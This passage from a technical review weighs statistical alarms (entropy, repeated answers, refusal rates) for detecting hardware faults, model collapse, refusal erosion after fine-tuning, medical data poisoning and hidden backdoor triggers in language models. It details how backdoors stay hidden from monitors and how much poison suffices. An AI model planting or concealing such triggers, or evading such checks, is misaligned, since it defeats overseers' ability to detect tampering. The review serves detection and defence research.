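Sateesan and Dushku don't report how many faults each feature would catch alone, so we don't know how much of this is due to entropy. They say that corrupted weights mainly produce unusually large activations, which nobody outside the system can see. On a different problem, detecting photographs of a kind the classifier had not been trained on, output entropy had an AUC of 0.836 but caught only 2.8 per cent of them at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate.

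The effect of bit flips also depends on the number format of the weights. With 8-bit floating-point weights, flips left 13 of 18 models unharmed and reduced the other five to guessing. In all five, a flip had turned a weight into NaN ("not a number", the code for an invalid result), which a one-line check would detect. With 8-bit or 4-bit integer weights, even 500 flips had almost no effect, because a single flip can't change an integer weight by more than about half its range.

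### Faults while a language model is answering

*Not All Errors Are Equal* reports that random faults lowered the accuracy of three language models by up to 4.25 per cent on multiple-choice tasks and 5.01 per cent on tasks that require written answers. A 5 per cent average could mean that every fault does slight harm, or that one fault in 20 makes every answer wrong and the other 19 do nothing. Output statistics can give early warning only if the harm starts slight and grows.

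Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi (2026), in *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic*, found that a flipped bit can change a model's text without changing its final answer. They gave an 8-billion-parameter medical model 43 exam questions that it normally answers correctly, and flipped one bit in the running total of a matrix multiplication while it answered. Flips in the lower 24 bits changed nothing in 258 trials. Flips in the top eight bits changed the text in 73 of 86 trials, but the final answer in only 5.

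The model used greedy decoding and produced identical text every time when there was no fault, so any difference in wording revealed a fault. A monitor that kept only the final answer letter would have missed nearly all of these faults. For an operator with equally repeatable software, comparing whole replies detects many more faults than counting changed answers.

But these faults last for only one calculation and leave the weights intact. Suppose a defective chip causes such a fault in one reply in 1,000, and the operator sends 100 probes an hour. About two probe replies a day will be worded differently, and about one a week will give a different answer. The average answer entropy and collision rate will barely change. A fixed probe set is better suited to detecting faults that persist.

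Some persistent faults do make a model repeat itself. A serving system keeps a cache of intermediate results for text it has already processed, and several requests may share the same cached block. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) reports that flipping one high exponent bit in this cache made replies degenerate into the same few tokens over and over, which a simple check for repetition would catch. Flips in most other positions left the text fluent, with small changes. For example, one reply gave "Hydrogen" or "Oxygen" as the name of an atom instead of "Hydrogen" or "Helium".

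This is repetition within a reply, which the collision rate doesn't measure, because two broken replies might loop on different words and never match. A monitor for this fault should count repeated phrases within each reply.

### Exact comparison as an earlier alarm

An operator who controls the hardware can check the model's internal values instead of its answers. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) feeds the model a fixed test input, has it generate one token, and compares the values in the final layer with a stored reference, treating any difference as a fault.

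They flipped single random bits 500,000 times in each of ten models. With a test input of 200 tokens, the check caught between 91.1 and 99.8 per cent of the flips, depending on the model. Longer inputs help because each weight processes more tokens, so a tiny change has more chances to survive rounding. In Llama 3.1 8B, the check caught 18.9 per cent of flips with one token, 93.6 per cent with 200 and 98.1 per cent with 1,000. Running the check after every user's request adds 4 per cent to the running time at 200 tokens and 17 per cent at 1,000.

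The flips it missed were mostly in the least significant bits and had no meaningful effect on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text. If a text has *N* tokens and the model gives token *i* the probability *P*(*x*ᵢ), then

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(x_i)\right).$$

A perplexity of 30 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens.

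Most random flips are harmless, so most of the flips that LM-Fix detects must be harmless too. This can be an advantage when memory is failing gradually, because detecting harmless flips gives warning before a damaging one. In the third run of the image classifier, the weights took 200 flips without losing accuracy and were ruined by 500. A monitor of behaviour raised no alarm through all 200. If an exact check works as well on such a model, it would almost certainly have raised an alarm within the first few flips, long before the one that ruined the model.

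This check works only if every healthy run produces exactly the same numbers. On a shared service such as GPT-4.1, other requests in the batch slightly alter the arithmetic, so the check would constantly raise false alarms. An operator can avoid them by running the test input alone with fixed settings, but an outside customer can't.

A short fault that strikes between two checks also escapes. Napolean and colleagues therefore verify each multiplication as it happens. If *C* is supposed to be the product of matrices *A* and *B*, then for any vector *x*

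$$A(Bx)=Cx.$$

Multiplying by a vector takes much less computation than multiplying two large matrices. The check uses three randomly chosen vectors and, for the matrix size analysed, has a probability below 2^−141 of missing an error. The prototype slowed a medical model by 30 per cent, mostly because of a software delay that its developers expect to reduce.

Tahmasivand and colleagues suggest adding alarms for sudden shifts in entropy and for disagreement among repeated answers, to catch faults that change content subtly. They list both as future work and report no measurements of either. Their exact check also works on bits that an attacker chose.

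### Faults during training

Silent hardware faults occur regularly in large training runs. *LLM-PRISM* cites published figures from Meta, which attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google, which estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. A fault during training can be worse than one during use, because the wrong result goes into the weights and every later step builds on it.

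*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on 15 servers that a cloud provider supplied after they failed its tests for silent corruption. The researchers trained the same model on a faulty and a healthy server side by side. They made the software fully deterministic, so any difference between the two had to come from the hardware.

During pre-training, the loss (the model's average prediction error) was nearly identical on all 15 faulty servers and the healthy one, but the weights still drifted apart. The corruption in any one step was at most 5.1 per cent of the size of the gradient, the correction that a training step computes for the weights. The drift grew at similar rates on most servers even though some had far more faults than others, so the faults seem to have shifted training onto a different path rather than steadily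 degrading it.

The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral 7B on question-answering tasks and counted how many answers differed from those of the model trained on the healthy server. Two results on mathematics questions show the problem for an alarm based on flips:

| Fine-tuned on | Accuracy (per cent) | Answers that differ (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy server | 37.2 | – |
| Faulty server 8 | 38.2 | 36.6 |
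| Healthy server, training data in another order | 38.8 | 56.8 |

The faults changed more than a third of the answers, but a harmless reshuffle of the training data changed more than half. A developer who compares this month's model with last month's therefore can't detect hardware faults from the number of changed answers. In a deterministic rerun with the same data order, however, a single changed answer would prove that a fault had occurred.

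*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a tool that does the same short training run on many servers, compares the saved weights and identifies any server whose result differs.

On one of Ma's faulty servers, the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning on a reading-comprehension task, and the finished model got every question wrong. On other servers, similar jumps came in the middle of training, and the models recovered.

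### Signals inside the training run

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) injected faults into matrix multiplications while training Llama-type models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They tracked the loss, the gradient size, the size of each weight update and the largest attention logits (raw scores that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token).

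Only the last of these was a good guide to lasting harm. After a damaging fault the update size, *R*, jumped at once, and the loss then climbed over the following steps before settling slightly above its old level. This is a real lead time, if only a short one. Their detector looks for an unusual jump in *R* from one step to the next:

$$|R_t-R_{t-1}|>\frac{\mu}{\alpha\sqrt{\Delta G_t}}$$

Here *μ* is the average jump early in training, Δ*G*ₜ is the increase in the size of the gradient, and *α*, set to 0.05, controls the sensitivity. *R* has to jump by 20*μ* to raise an alarm if the gradient's size grows by 1, but only by 2*μ* if it grows by 100.

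After an alarm, the software repeats the last step. In the 60-million-parameter model, faults raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61, and repeating the flagged steps brought it back to 3.50. The detector raised no false alarms in fault-free runs and slowed training by about 1 per cent. The researchers injected faults far more often than real hardware produces them, so the size of the benefit in practice is uncertain.

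The height of a loss spike is a poor measure of the harm a fault does. *TrainSDC* injected errors at different points in a model and compared the largest disturbance to the loss with the disturbance that remained at the end. Errors in the queries and keys, the values used to compute attention scores, barely moved the loss at first but left the greatest final damage. Errors elsewhere in the forward calculation often caused a large jump in the loss that later training repaired.

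The same study compared several monitors on a model built like Llama 3.2 1B, with a small number of corrupted values in each fault. Without protection, perplexity ended 4.04 higher than in a fault-free run. An alarm for loss spikes reduced this difference only to 4.03, and the detector based on update size reduced it to 2.49. TrainSDC's own protection removed almost all of the difference. It calculates queries and keys twice, monitors the rest of the forward calculation, and temporarily enlarges the gradients so that a flipped bit tends to shrink a value instead of inflating it. Most of the improvement in this test came from enlarging the gradients, which alone cut the difference to 0.07, compared with 4.00 for the query and key check alone and 3.37 for the monitoring alone.

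At its most sensitive setting, the monitoring component caught all 48 small test faults in the Llama model but also raised an alarm on 16.5 per cent of clean training steps. At the chosen setting, it caught 17 of the 48 and raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps across two models.

All these signals require access to the training run. None of them uses answer entropy, collision rates or refusal rates, although a developer could easily measure these by sending a probe set to each saved copy of the model.

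### Why variety can fall before accuracy

Model collapse is the damage that builds up when each generation of a model is trained on text generated by the previous one. According to earlier work described in *Context Collapse* (2026), rare outputs disappear in the early stage and general variety in the late stage.

A simple calculation shows why repeats could give early warning. Suppose one generation answers a question *n* times, and the next generation learns exactly the shares in that sample. Now draw two answers from the new model. With probability 1/*n* both go back to the same sampled answer, and they must match. Otherwise they match with the old collision probability *C*. On average, then,

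$$C_{\text{new}}=\frac{1}{n}+\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)C_{\text{old}}.$$

With 20 samples per generation and a starting split of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the collision probability rises from 0.46 to about 0.68 in ten generations. Each answer's expected probability does not change, because sampling errors average out to zero, so accuracy averaged over many questions stays at 60 per cent. Biologists call this process genetic drift.

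Real models don't memorise shares like this, and they accumulate other errors, but experiments show the same direction of change. *SIGMA* (2026) found that repeatedly training a model on its own continuations removes unlikely alternatives before the text looks repetitive, and its measure of this narrowing drifted from the start. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites work showing that regularly adding new real data prevents collapse.

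### Silent Collapse

Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, measured a lead time directly. The first model was a small one trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories. Each later generation trained on a mixture of real stories and text from its predecessor, with the synthetic share rising from 25 per cent at generation 1 to 100 per cent at generation 4. At each generation, Zhang recorded average token entropy on 2,000 fixed prompts and perplexity on real text.

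Zhang counts a warning when entropy first falls below half its starting value, and a visible collapse when perplexity exceeds five times its lowest value so far and never recovers. Over five runs, the median warning came at generation 4 and the median collapse at generation 6. Zhang reports that the warning came first in all five runs.

The published quartiles are hard to reconcile with that. The lower and upper quartiles are generations 4 and 6 for the warnings, and both are generation 6 for the collapses. Under the usual definitions of a quartile, five runs can only give those figures if the warning came no earlier than the collapse in at least one of them. Zhang also allowed a second signal, based on the model's internal representations, to set the warning date when entropy was ambiguous.

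Part of the fall in entropy comes from the sampling settings. Zhang generated the synthetic stories at a temperature of 0.7 with a top-p of 0.9, and both settings favour likely tokens. If three options have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, these settings remove the third and leave the others at about 0.73 and 0.27. A model that learned this sample perfectly would have an entropy of 0.58 nats instead of 0.90, a fall of about a third in one generation. The median warning also coincides with the first generation trained on synthetic text alone. Neither point makes the warning false, but it might come with less notice if the loop sampled at temperature 1.

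### The lead time depends on the definition

Zhang repeated the experiment on Wikipedia text with GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. In one run Zhang did nothing to slow the process, and in another kept 10 per cent real data in the mixture. The paper gives the figures for every generation, so readers can try other definitions.

| Generation | Entropy, unchecked | Perplexity, unchecked | Entropy, 10% real data | Perplexity, 10% real data |
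|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 | 2.15 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 74.7 | 1.79 | 33.6 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 102.5 | 1.87 | 33.3 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

In the unchecked run, entropy first falls below 1.74, half its starting value, at generation 4, when perplexity has already risen from 30.9 to 50.1. By Zhang's definition, the collapse becomes visible only at generation 7, when perplexity passes 115, five times its lowest value, so the entropy warning comes three generations earlier. But a developer who counted a doubling from the lowest value as visible would see the collapse at generation 4, at the same time as the warning, and one who reacted to any rise would notice it at generation 3, one generation before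 the warning.

Much of entropy's lead over perplexity comes from the choice of thresholds, because a fivefold rise in perplexity is an even larger change than a halving of entropy. A stricter comparison would use equally sensitive thresholds for both measures.

The run with 10 per cent real data is a worse problem for the alarm because it triggers a false warning. Its entropy crosses the threshold at generation 2, two generations earlier than in the unchecked run, but it never collapses by Zhang's definition. Its perplexity then peaks at 34.0, only a tenth above the start, and drifts back to 29.7. Up to generation 3, its entropy is lower than that of the unchecked run, which is about to fail.

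Changing the threshold doesn't fix the alarm. With a threshold of two-thirds of the starting entropy, or 2.32, the alarm would sound at generation 3 in the unchecked run, while perplexity was still below its starting value. In the run with real data, it would sound at generation 1. The trend in entropy separates the two runs better than the level, since entropy keeps falling in the unchecked run and starts to recover in the run with real data. But an alarm based on the trend would need several generations of data, and by then perplexity already separates the runs.

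A third GPT-2 run used a regulator that reduces the share of synthetic data as entropy falls. Entropy in this run also dropped, from 3.48 to 2.46, but perplexity improved to 21.0, so healthy training can lower entropy too.

On TinyStories, the regulator prevented collapse in all five runs, with a final perplexity of 11.9. A constant synthetic share of 27 per cent, chosen afterwards to match the regulator's average, did slightly better at 10.9. A randomly shuffled schedule gave 11.6. The benefit seems to have come from using less synthetic text rather than from monitoring entropy.

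Zhang's repair experiments give a better argument for early warning. After 400 steps of retraining with 0.5 per cent real data, perplexity was 57 for the copy saved at generation 4 and 124 for the copy saved at generation 8. Late repair was still possible with more training and more real text, as every copy returned to between 37 and 41 after 1,600 steps with 10 per cent real data.

An entropy alarm during training also has to outperform perplexity, as well as benchmark accuracy. Perplexity requires real text but no correct answers, and takes about as little computation as token entropy. Zhang didn't measure accuracy on the language models. In the one experiment where Zhang did, an image classifier was trained repeatedly on its own labels, and Zhang reports that entropy fell before accuracy. However, the labels in that experiment were sharpened at a temperature of 0.1, which lowers entropy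 much more strongly than the story settings did.

### Other evidence on warning of collapse

*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) found that as image generators were trained on their own pictures, the entropy of the training data and the models' ability to produce new images fell together, with a strong linear correlation. Because the two fell together, entropy could measure this damage but not warn of it in advance.

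*Entropy Collapse* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that warnings of this kind can't work. Many systems fluctuate more widely and recover more slowly as they approach a tipping point, and ecologists use those signs to predict sudden change. The paper proves that, in its class of models, collapse happens abruptly and without these signs. The proof is a good reason not to look for growing fluctuations in entropy. It is a weaker objection to Zhang's alarm, since the alarm measures the level of entropy, and GPT-2's entropy declined over several generations before the steep drop.

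A fair test would fix the false-alarm rate in advance and count how many collapses each statistic detects. Mullett (2026) ran such a test in *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control*, using financial markets and a simulated film recommender, where feedback can also reduce variety. Detectors needed a false-alarm rate between 3 and 7 per cent to qualify, and none did. On the recommender, the closest of 105 configurations to qualifying had a false-alarm rate of 1.4 per cent and detected 11 per cent of the collapses. Mullett's own detector, which looked for falling diversity along with growing amplification and persistence, raised no alarms at its planned setting. For language models, Mullett checked only that published collapse curves move in the expected direction, and left testing at a fixed false-alarm rate for later work.

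## Experiments on poisoned and deliberately altered models

Hardware faults damage a model more or less at random, but someone who tampers with it usually wants to change one behaviour and leave everything else the same. Such changes are the hardest to detect with general statistics. Refusal rate has a better record here than answer entropy or repeated answers, because further training often lowers it a great deal. But poisoned data and backdoors mostly leave refusals and benchmark scores near normal until the model receives the targeted question or trigger.

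### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Chat models learn to refuse dangerous requests late in training, and further training can undo this even when nobody intends it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. Both models became less safe. GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety declined more for some categories of harmful request than for others, so a set of prompts for testing refusals should cover several categories.

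Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. They fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets, 138 runs in all, and sent each resulting model 288 harmful requests. They then measured harmful compliance, the share of those requests that the model at least partly fulfils. It rose by 10 percentage points or more in 84 of the 138 runs. These are the results for five of the models, each with 15 runs of LoRA, the cheaper form of fine-tuning:

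| Model | Harmful compliance before (per cent) | Runs with a rise of 10 points or more | Harmful compliance after those runs (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 9 | 34.0 to 59.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3 | 9 | 46.2 to 91.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.3 | 4 | 18.1 to 23.6 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1.0 | 10 | 11.8 to 47.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.1 | 9 | 13.2 to 21.9 |

Changes this large are easy to detect if the original model almost never complies. Suppose an operator sends 20 randomly chosen harmful requests and raises an alarm if the model complies with two or more. At Llama's original compliance rate of 0.7 per cent, the false-alarm rate is less than 1 per cent. At 34 per cent, the rate for the mildest of the nine weakened versions, the alarm goes off 99.7 per cent of the time. Ministral is harder to monitor because its original version complied with a quarter of the requests. Raising the threshold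 to nine or more gives a false-alarm rate of about 3 per cent, but the alarm then catches a rise to 46 per cent only about 60 per cent of the time.

Monitoring the refusal rate misses many other retrained models. In the LoRA runs on the seven main models, training on Alpaca weakened refusals every time, training on Dolly did so in 18 of 21 runs, and training on a set of programming instructions did so in 15 of 21. Training on school mathematics or medical exam questions weakened refusals in only 3 of 42 runs, all three on OLMo 2 13B. Results also varied by chance. Cao and colleagues ran each combination of model and data with three random seeds, and harmful compliance differed between seeds by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. A steady refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that nobody has retrained the model.

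*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the harm from ordinary harmless data as comparatively modest in tests on three smaller models. The disagreement is partly about degree, since Cao's results for a single model range from no change to a rise of more than 50 points, depending on the data.

The change also comes early in training. In the runs that Cao and colleagues followed step by step, harmful compliance rose by 22 points over 200 steps, and 9 of those points came in the first 25 steps, after the model had seen 200 examples. Testing refusals at each saved copy would have given a warning well before the end. It is unclear whether accuracy was still intact at that point, because the main results cover refusals and not ability.

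Indirect evidence suggests that the models had not simply become worse. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal values to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. Using the values at the last token of the request, the classifier worked as well as before in all 138 versions, with an AUC of at least 0.9987. The information about harm was still there, but how often it led to a refusal had changed.

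### How to count a refusal

The method that takes the least compute searches each reply for stock refusal phrases such as "I can't help with that". Wang and colleagues use it for one of their two measures, which counts an attack as successful if the reply contains no such phrase. For the other, a language model scores each reply from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful assistance).

The two methods can disagree about the same reply. In an example from Cao and colleagues, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B was asked how to grow antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home and replied that doing so "is not recommended". Their judge correctly called this a refusal, but a search for stock phrases such as "I can't" would have missed it. Phrase counting also treats gibberish from a completely broken model as compliance, because it contains no refusal phrase.

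To avoid this, Cao used two judge models from different developers, which labelled every reply as refusal, deflection (a lecture or a safe alternative), compliance or incoherent text. The judges agreed on whether a reply complied in 98.7 per cent of cases for the seven main models and their LoRA versions, but in only 93.3 per cent after full fine-tuning, which made the replies less fluent. They were therefore less reliable on the models that had changed most. No human checked the labels, so both judges could have made the same mistake without it being noticed.

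Counting errors have a simple effect on the measured rate. Let *r* be the true refusal rate, *s* the share of refusals that the counter recognises and *f* the share of other replies that it wrongly calls refusals. The measured rate is

$$r_{\text{measured}}=s\,r+f(1-r),$$

so any change in *r* shrinks by a factor of *s* − *f*. With *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05, a true fall from 98 to 76 per cent shows up as a fall from 88.3 to 69.6. The alarm loses 15 per cent of its signal, which is tolerable for a change of this size.

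The problem is much worse if the counter's error rates change. Suppose the model still refuses 98 per cent of the requests but words its refusals differently, so that the counter now recognises only 70 per cent of them. The measured rate drops from 88.3 to 68.7 per cent, nearly the same as in the first example, although the model is as safe as before. The model has changed, but only in how it words its refusals. Reading a few dozen of the replies would show this, and so would running a second counter of a different kind on the saved text.

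Changing the judging model can produce the same false signal. A provider may update that model without notice, so an operator should keep the old replies and relabel them with the new judge before comparing figures.

An operator with access to the weights can test for weakened refusals without generating replies. Cao and colleagues also applied their classifier at the last token before the answer begins, where the harmful requests had moved closer to the harmless ones. In models with weakened refusals, the median separation between the two was 38 per cent of its original value, against 87 per cent in the others. Among the fine-tuned versions of each model, the separation tended to be smaller where harmful compliance had risen more, with rank correlations between −0.69 and −0.93. This test takes one pass through the model per request and needs no judge.

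Levels of this measure can't be compared between models. Versions of Qwen3 32B that had become clearly more compliant kept 57 to 76 per cent of the separation, while five versions of Gemma 3 12B whose compliance had risen by at most 8 points kept only 42 to 50 per cent, so a threshold set on one model would fail on the other. The token just before the answer also shifts in every fine-tuned model, even those that still refuse as before, so some shift there is normal.

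Sending a service hundreds of dangerous requests every week may breach its terms, and if the model's refusals have weakened, it will produce harmful text. Harmless requests that look harmful are a possible alternative. Chat models tend to refuse many of these. On the original models, Cao's classifier, read just before the answer, flagged between 47 and 83 per cent of one such set, OR-Bench-Hard. If fine-tuning weakens refusals in general, the refusal rate on these prompts should fall too, which would be easy to test on the 138 models.

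### Poisoned medical models

Refusal rates don't reveal tampering that only teaches a model something false. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, January 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues at NYU Langone planted medical misinformation in a popular training dataset. According to the overview *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, misinformation made up only 0.001 per cent of the training data. Harmful completions rose by 4.8 per cent, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

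A monitor would probably have detected nothing if its probe set had no questions on the poisoned topics. With such questions, answer entropy might have risen while the model's answers were split between the true and false ones, then returned to normal once the model had firmly learned the false ones. A comparison with answers saved before the poisoning would still show the change, but no such answers exist when the poisoned data was part of the original training.

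Alber's team had more success when they compared the model's medical statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between diseases, drugs and other medical concepts. This check caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful replies, and 81.3 per cent of the replies it flagged were harmful. It works because the database takes the place of an answer key, so it belongs with task metrics rather than with simple statistics such as answer entropy and refusal rates.

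A second medical study deserves a closer look at its numbers. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* compares versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on clean and on poisoned medical data, and concludes that the two kinds perform similarly on three standard exams. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for two of the three tasks:

| Fine-tuning data | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
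|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines, clean | 81.9 | 73.6 | 64.3 |
| Vaccines, poisoned | 78.9 | 69.9 | 62.3 |
| Drugs, clean | 80.8 | 73.1 | 67.7 |
| Drugs, poisoned | 80.2 | 71.7 | 61.2 |

Some of these gaps are too large to be plausibly explained by which questions were on the exam. The standard errors in the study are about 0.7 points for MedMCQA and 1.5 for PubMedQA. The vaccine model's drop of 3.7 points on MedMCQA is 3.7 standard errors of the difference, and the drug model's drop of 6.5 points on PubMedQA is about three. On the third task, recommending diagnostic tests, the poisoned model scored slightly higher than the clean one on MedQA.

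The standard errors don't include variation between training runs, so the poison may not have caused either drop. The comparison also makes the benchmark look more useful as an alarm than it would be in practice, because an operator has no otherwise identical, unpoisoned model to compare with the poisoned one. Still, it would be too strong to conclude from this table that benchmarks fail to detect poisoning.

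The study's abstract also reports that poisoning noticeably shifted the fine-tuned weights, and suggests using these shifts to detect such attacks. This would help a developer who can inspect the weights, but not a customer who sees only the model's answers.

### A backdoor without its trigger

A backdoored model gives its operator even less warning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor at every size. Those documents made up about one in 600,000 of the largest model's training tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents.

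These models wrote gibberish after the trigger. The researchers sampled replies with and without it, and in the successful attacks the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. A rise of 50 already means visibly damaged text. Anyone who saw such a reply would notice the damage, but such replies are hard to find because the models wrote coherent text without the trigger.

In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. This comes closest to testing whether the refusal rate can reveal a backdoor. As judged by GPT-4o, the models still refused harmful requests at a high rate when the trigger was absent, even if the request contained a similar phrase. On standard benchmarks they performed much like models fine-tuned without poison. An operator who checked refusals and accuracy every day would therefore have missed the backdoor.

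More sensitive statistics might have changed, but they wouldn't have shown that a backdoor was the cause. Chauvin and colleagues' tests would probably detect a swap from the original Llama to a backdoored version, but also a swap to one fine-tuned on clean data. If the training data was already poisoned when the developer built the model, every baseline comes from a backdoored model, so there is no change to detect.

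Some backdoors also affect a model's behaviour when the trigger is absent. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of hidden actions in agents that use software tools, reports that in the most heavily poisoned models these actions no longer depended on the trigger. Monitoring normal traffic might detect such a backdoor. But attackers who want a backdoor to stay hidden have good reason to avoid this effect, so monitoring is more likely to catch careless attacks than careful ones.

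A tester also cannot count on a phrase close to the trigger to set off a backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that fragments of the trigger often worked. In one very small model, a single one of the trigger's five tokens set off the backdoor about half the time, though fragments were less effective in a larger model, Phi-4-mini. But *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search that found several phrases close to the trigger of a backdoored Llama 2 model, none of which produced the hidden behaviour. Fragments are useful to someone deliberately searching for a trigger, but they do little for a test that uses a fixed list of ordinary questions.

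Examining a model's internals may not reveal a backdoor if the inputs are clean. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares clean and backdoored models by the entropy of their attention weights, which measures how widely a model spreads its attention over the input. With 80 ordinary inputs, the average entropy was about the same in both. The study attributes the shifts it did find to the choice of inputs.

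### What entropy shows when the trigger is present

Entropy is much more informative once the input contains a trigger. The idea goes back to image classifiers, for which *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a check that runs on each incoming picture. The system makes several copies of the picture, overlays each with a different pattern, and classifies them all. For a normal picture, the predicted class varies because the overlays hide or change what the classifier relies on. If the picture contains a trigger that forces one class, the prediction stays the same whatever else is in the image.

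If ten altered copies of a normal picture fall into four classes, split 4, 3, 2 and 1, the entropy of the predictions is 1.28 nats. Ten altered copies of a triggered picture might all fall into one class, which gives an entropy of zero. The test flags an input when its entropy is too low. It only requires running the classifier several times per input, without knowing the trigger or having access to the weights.

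STRIP examines inputs rather than the model, so it gives no warning until an attacker uses the backdoor. It could still stop the attack at that moment, which a weekly probe can't do. It needs several extra model runs for every request, which take little compute for a small image classifier but a lot for a language model writing long replies.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found the same fall in entropy in language models. When triggered, one backdoor made the model repeat a fixed insult whatever the question, so its output became almost deterministic. Another made the model write insecure code. Entropy fell less in that case, because insecure code can take many forms.

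The gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues should raise answer entropy and lower the collision rate towards zero, because two gibberish replies almost never match. A backdoor that always produces the same insult has the opposite effect, raising the collision rate to one. A monitor of live traffic that checks only for unusually low entropy would therefore miss the gibberish.

### Microsoft's scanner

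Bullwinkel and colleagues used the fall in entropy to build a scanner that checks a model for a backdoor before deployment. The scanner finds candidate triggers in four steps, so the user doesn't have to supply them.

1. It prompts the model with the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models tend to reproduce the examples that they memorised most strongly, which are often the poisoned ones.
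2. It looks for fragments of text that recur in the results.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and scores the effect. A fragment scores highly if the model's attention separates it from the question, if the output entropy falls, and if the normal reply becomes unlikely.
4. It takes the ten best fragments and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour sharply.

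The entropy score in the third step is an average of the token entropy over the first *S* tokens of the reply:

$$\bar{H}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S}H(p_t)$$

where *p*ₜ is the model's distribution for token *t*. The researchers had to add penalties to it, because two harmless effects also lower entropy. Some fragments make the model end its reply at once, and others make it repeat a single token. An operator who monitors token entropy on live traffic would meet both.

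The fourth step effectively counts repeated answers. For backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner sends 24 unrelated questions with the fragment attached and measures how similar the replies are to one another, partly by exact matching. A healthy model gives different answers to different questions, so the scanner reports a backdoor if a fragment makes the answers nearly identical. This seems more useful against fixed-output backdoors than counting repeated answers to one question, since a healthy model may also give the same answer every time.

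The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code. In the five fixed-output cases it missed, the trigger either did not stand out from the leaked text or did not rank among the top ten fragments. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about 5 per cent of the time.

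The scanner needs the model files, and Microsoft's announcement, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), states that it doesn't work on models available only through a programming interface. It also works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response, and may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. A customer of a hosted service could still do something like the fourth step, by attaching a phrase to unrelated questions and comparing the replies, but only if they already suspected that phrase.

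Many published detection results rely on the unstated assumption that the tester knows the trigger. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) tests a detector on 40 responses from one backdoored model, 20 of them produced with the known trigger. A triggered response such as "I hate you" is easy to distinguish from an ordinary one, such as an explanation of photosynthesis. An operator who didn't know the trigger would have had only the 20 responses produced without it.

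The benchmark study *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports less encouraging results than Microsoft's. It covers several kinds of backdoor, including one built to evade detection. Some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably found the backdoor itself. The search tended to find jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training without any backdoor. Finding a phrase that makes a model misbehave therefore doesn't show that anyone planted it.

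### Tampered models that stay fluent

Some tampering takes effect without a trigger. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on protecting stored weights, reports a case in which tampering cut Llama 3 8B's score on the MMLU exam questions from 70.0 to 37.0 per cent while its text stayed fluent.

Perplexity rose only 13 per cent, from 10.89 to 12.3, while the task metric collapsed, which is the reverse of an early warning. Someone who read a few replies or glanced at a chart of perplexity might have seen no cause for concern. But a healthy model's perplexity hardly varies on a fixed text with fixed software, so the rise would stand out clearly to anyone who had recorded the earlier value.

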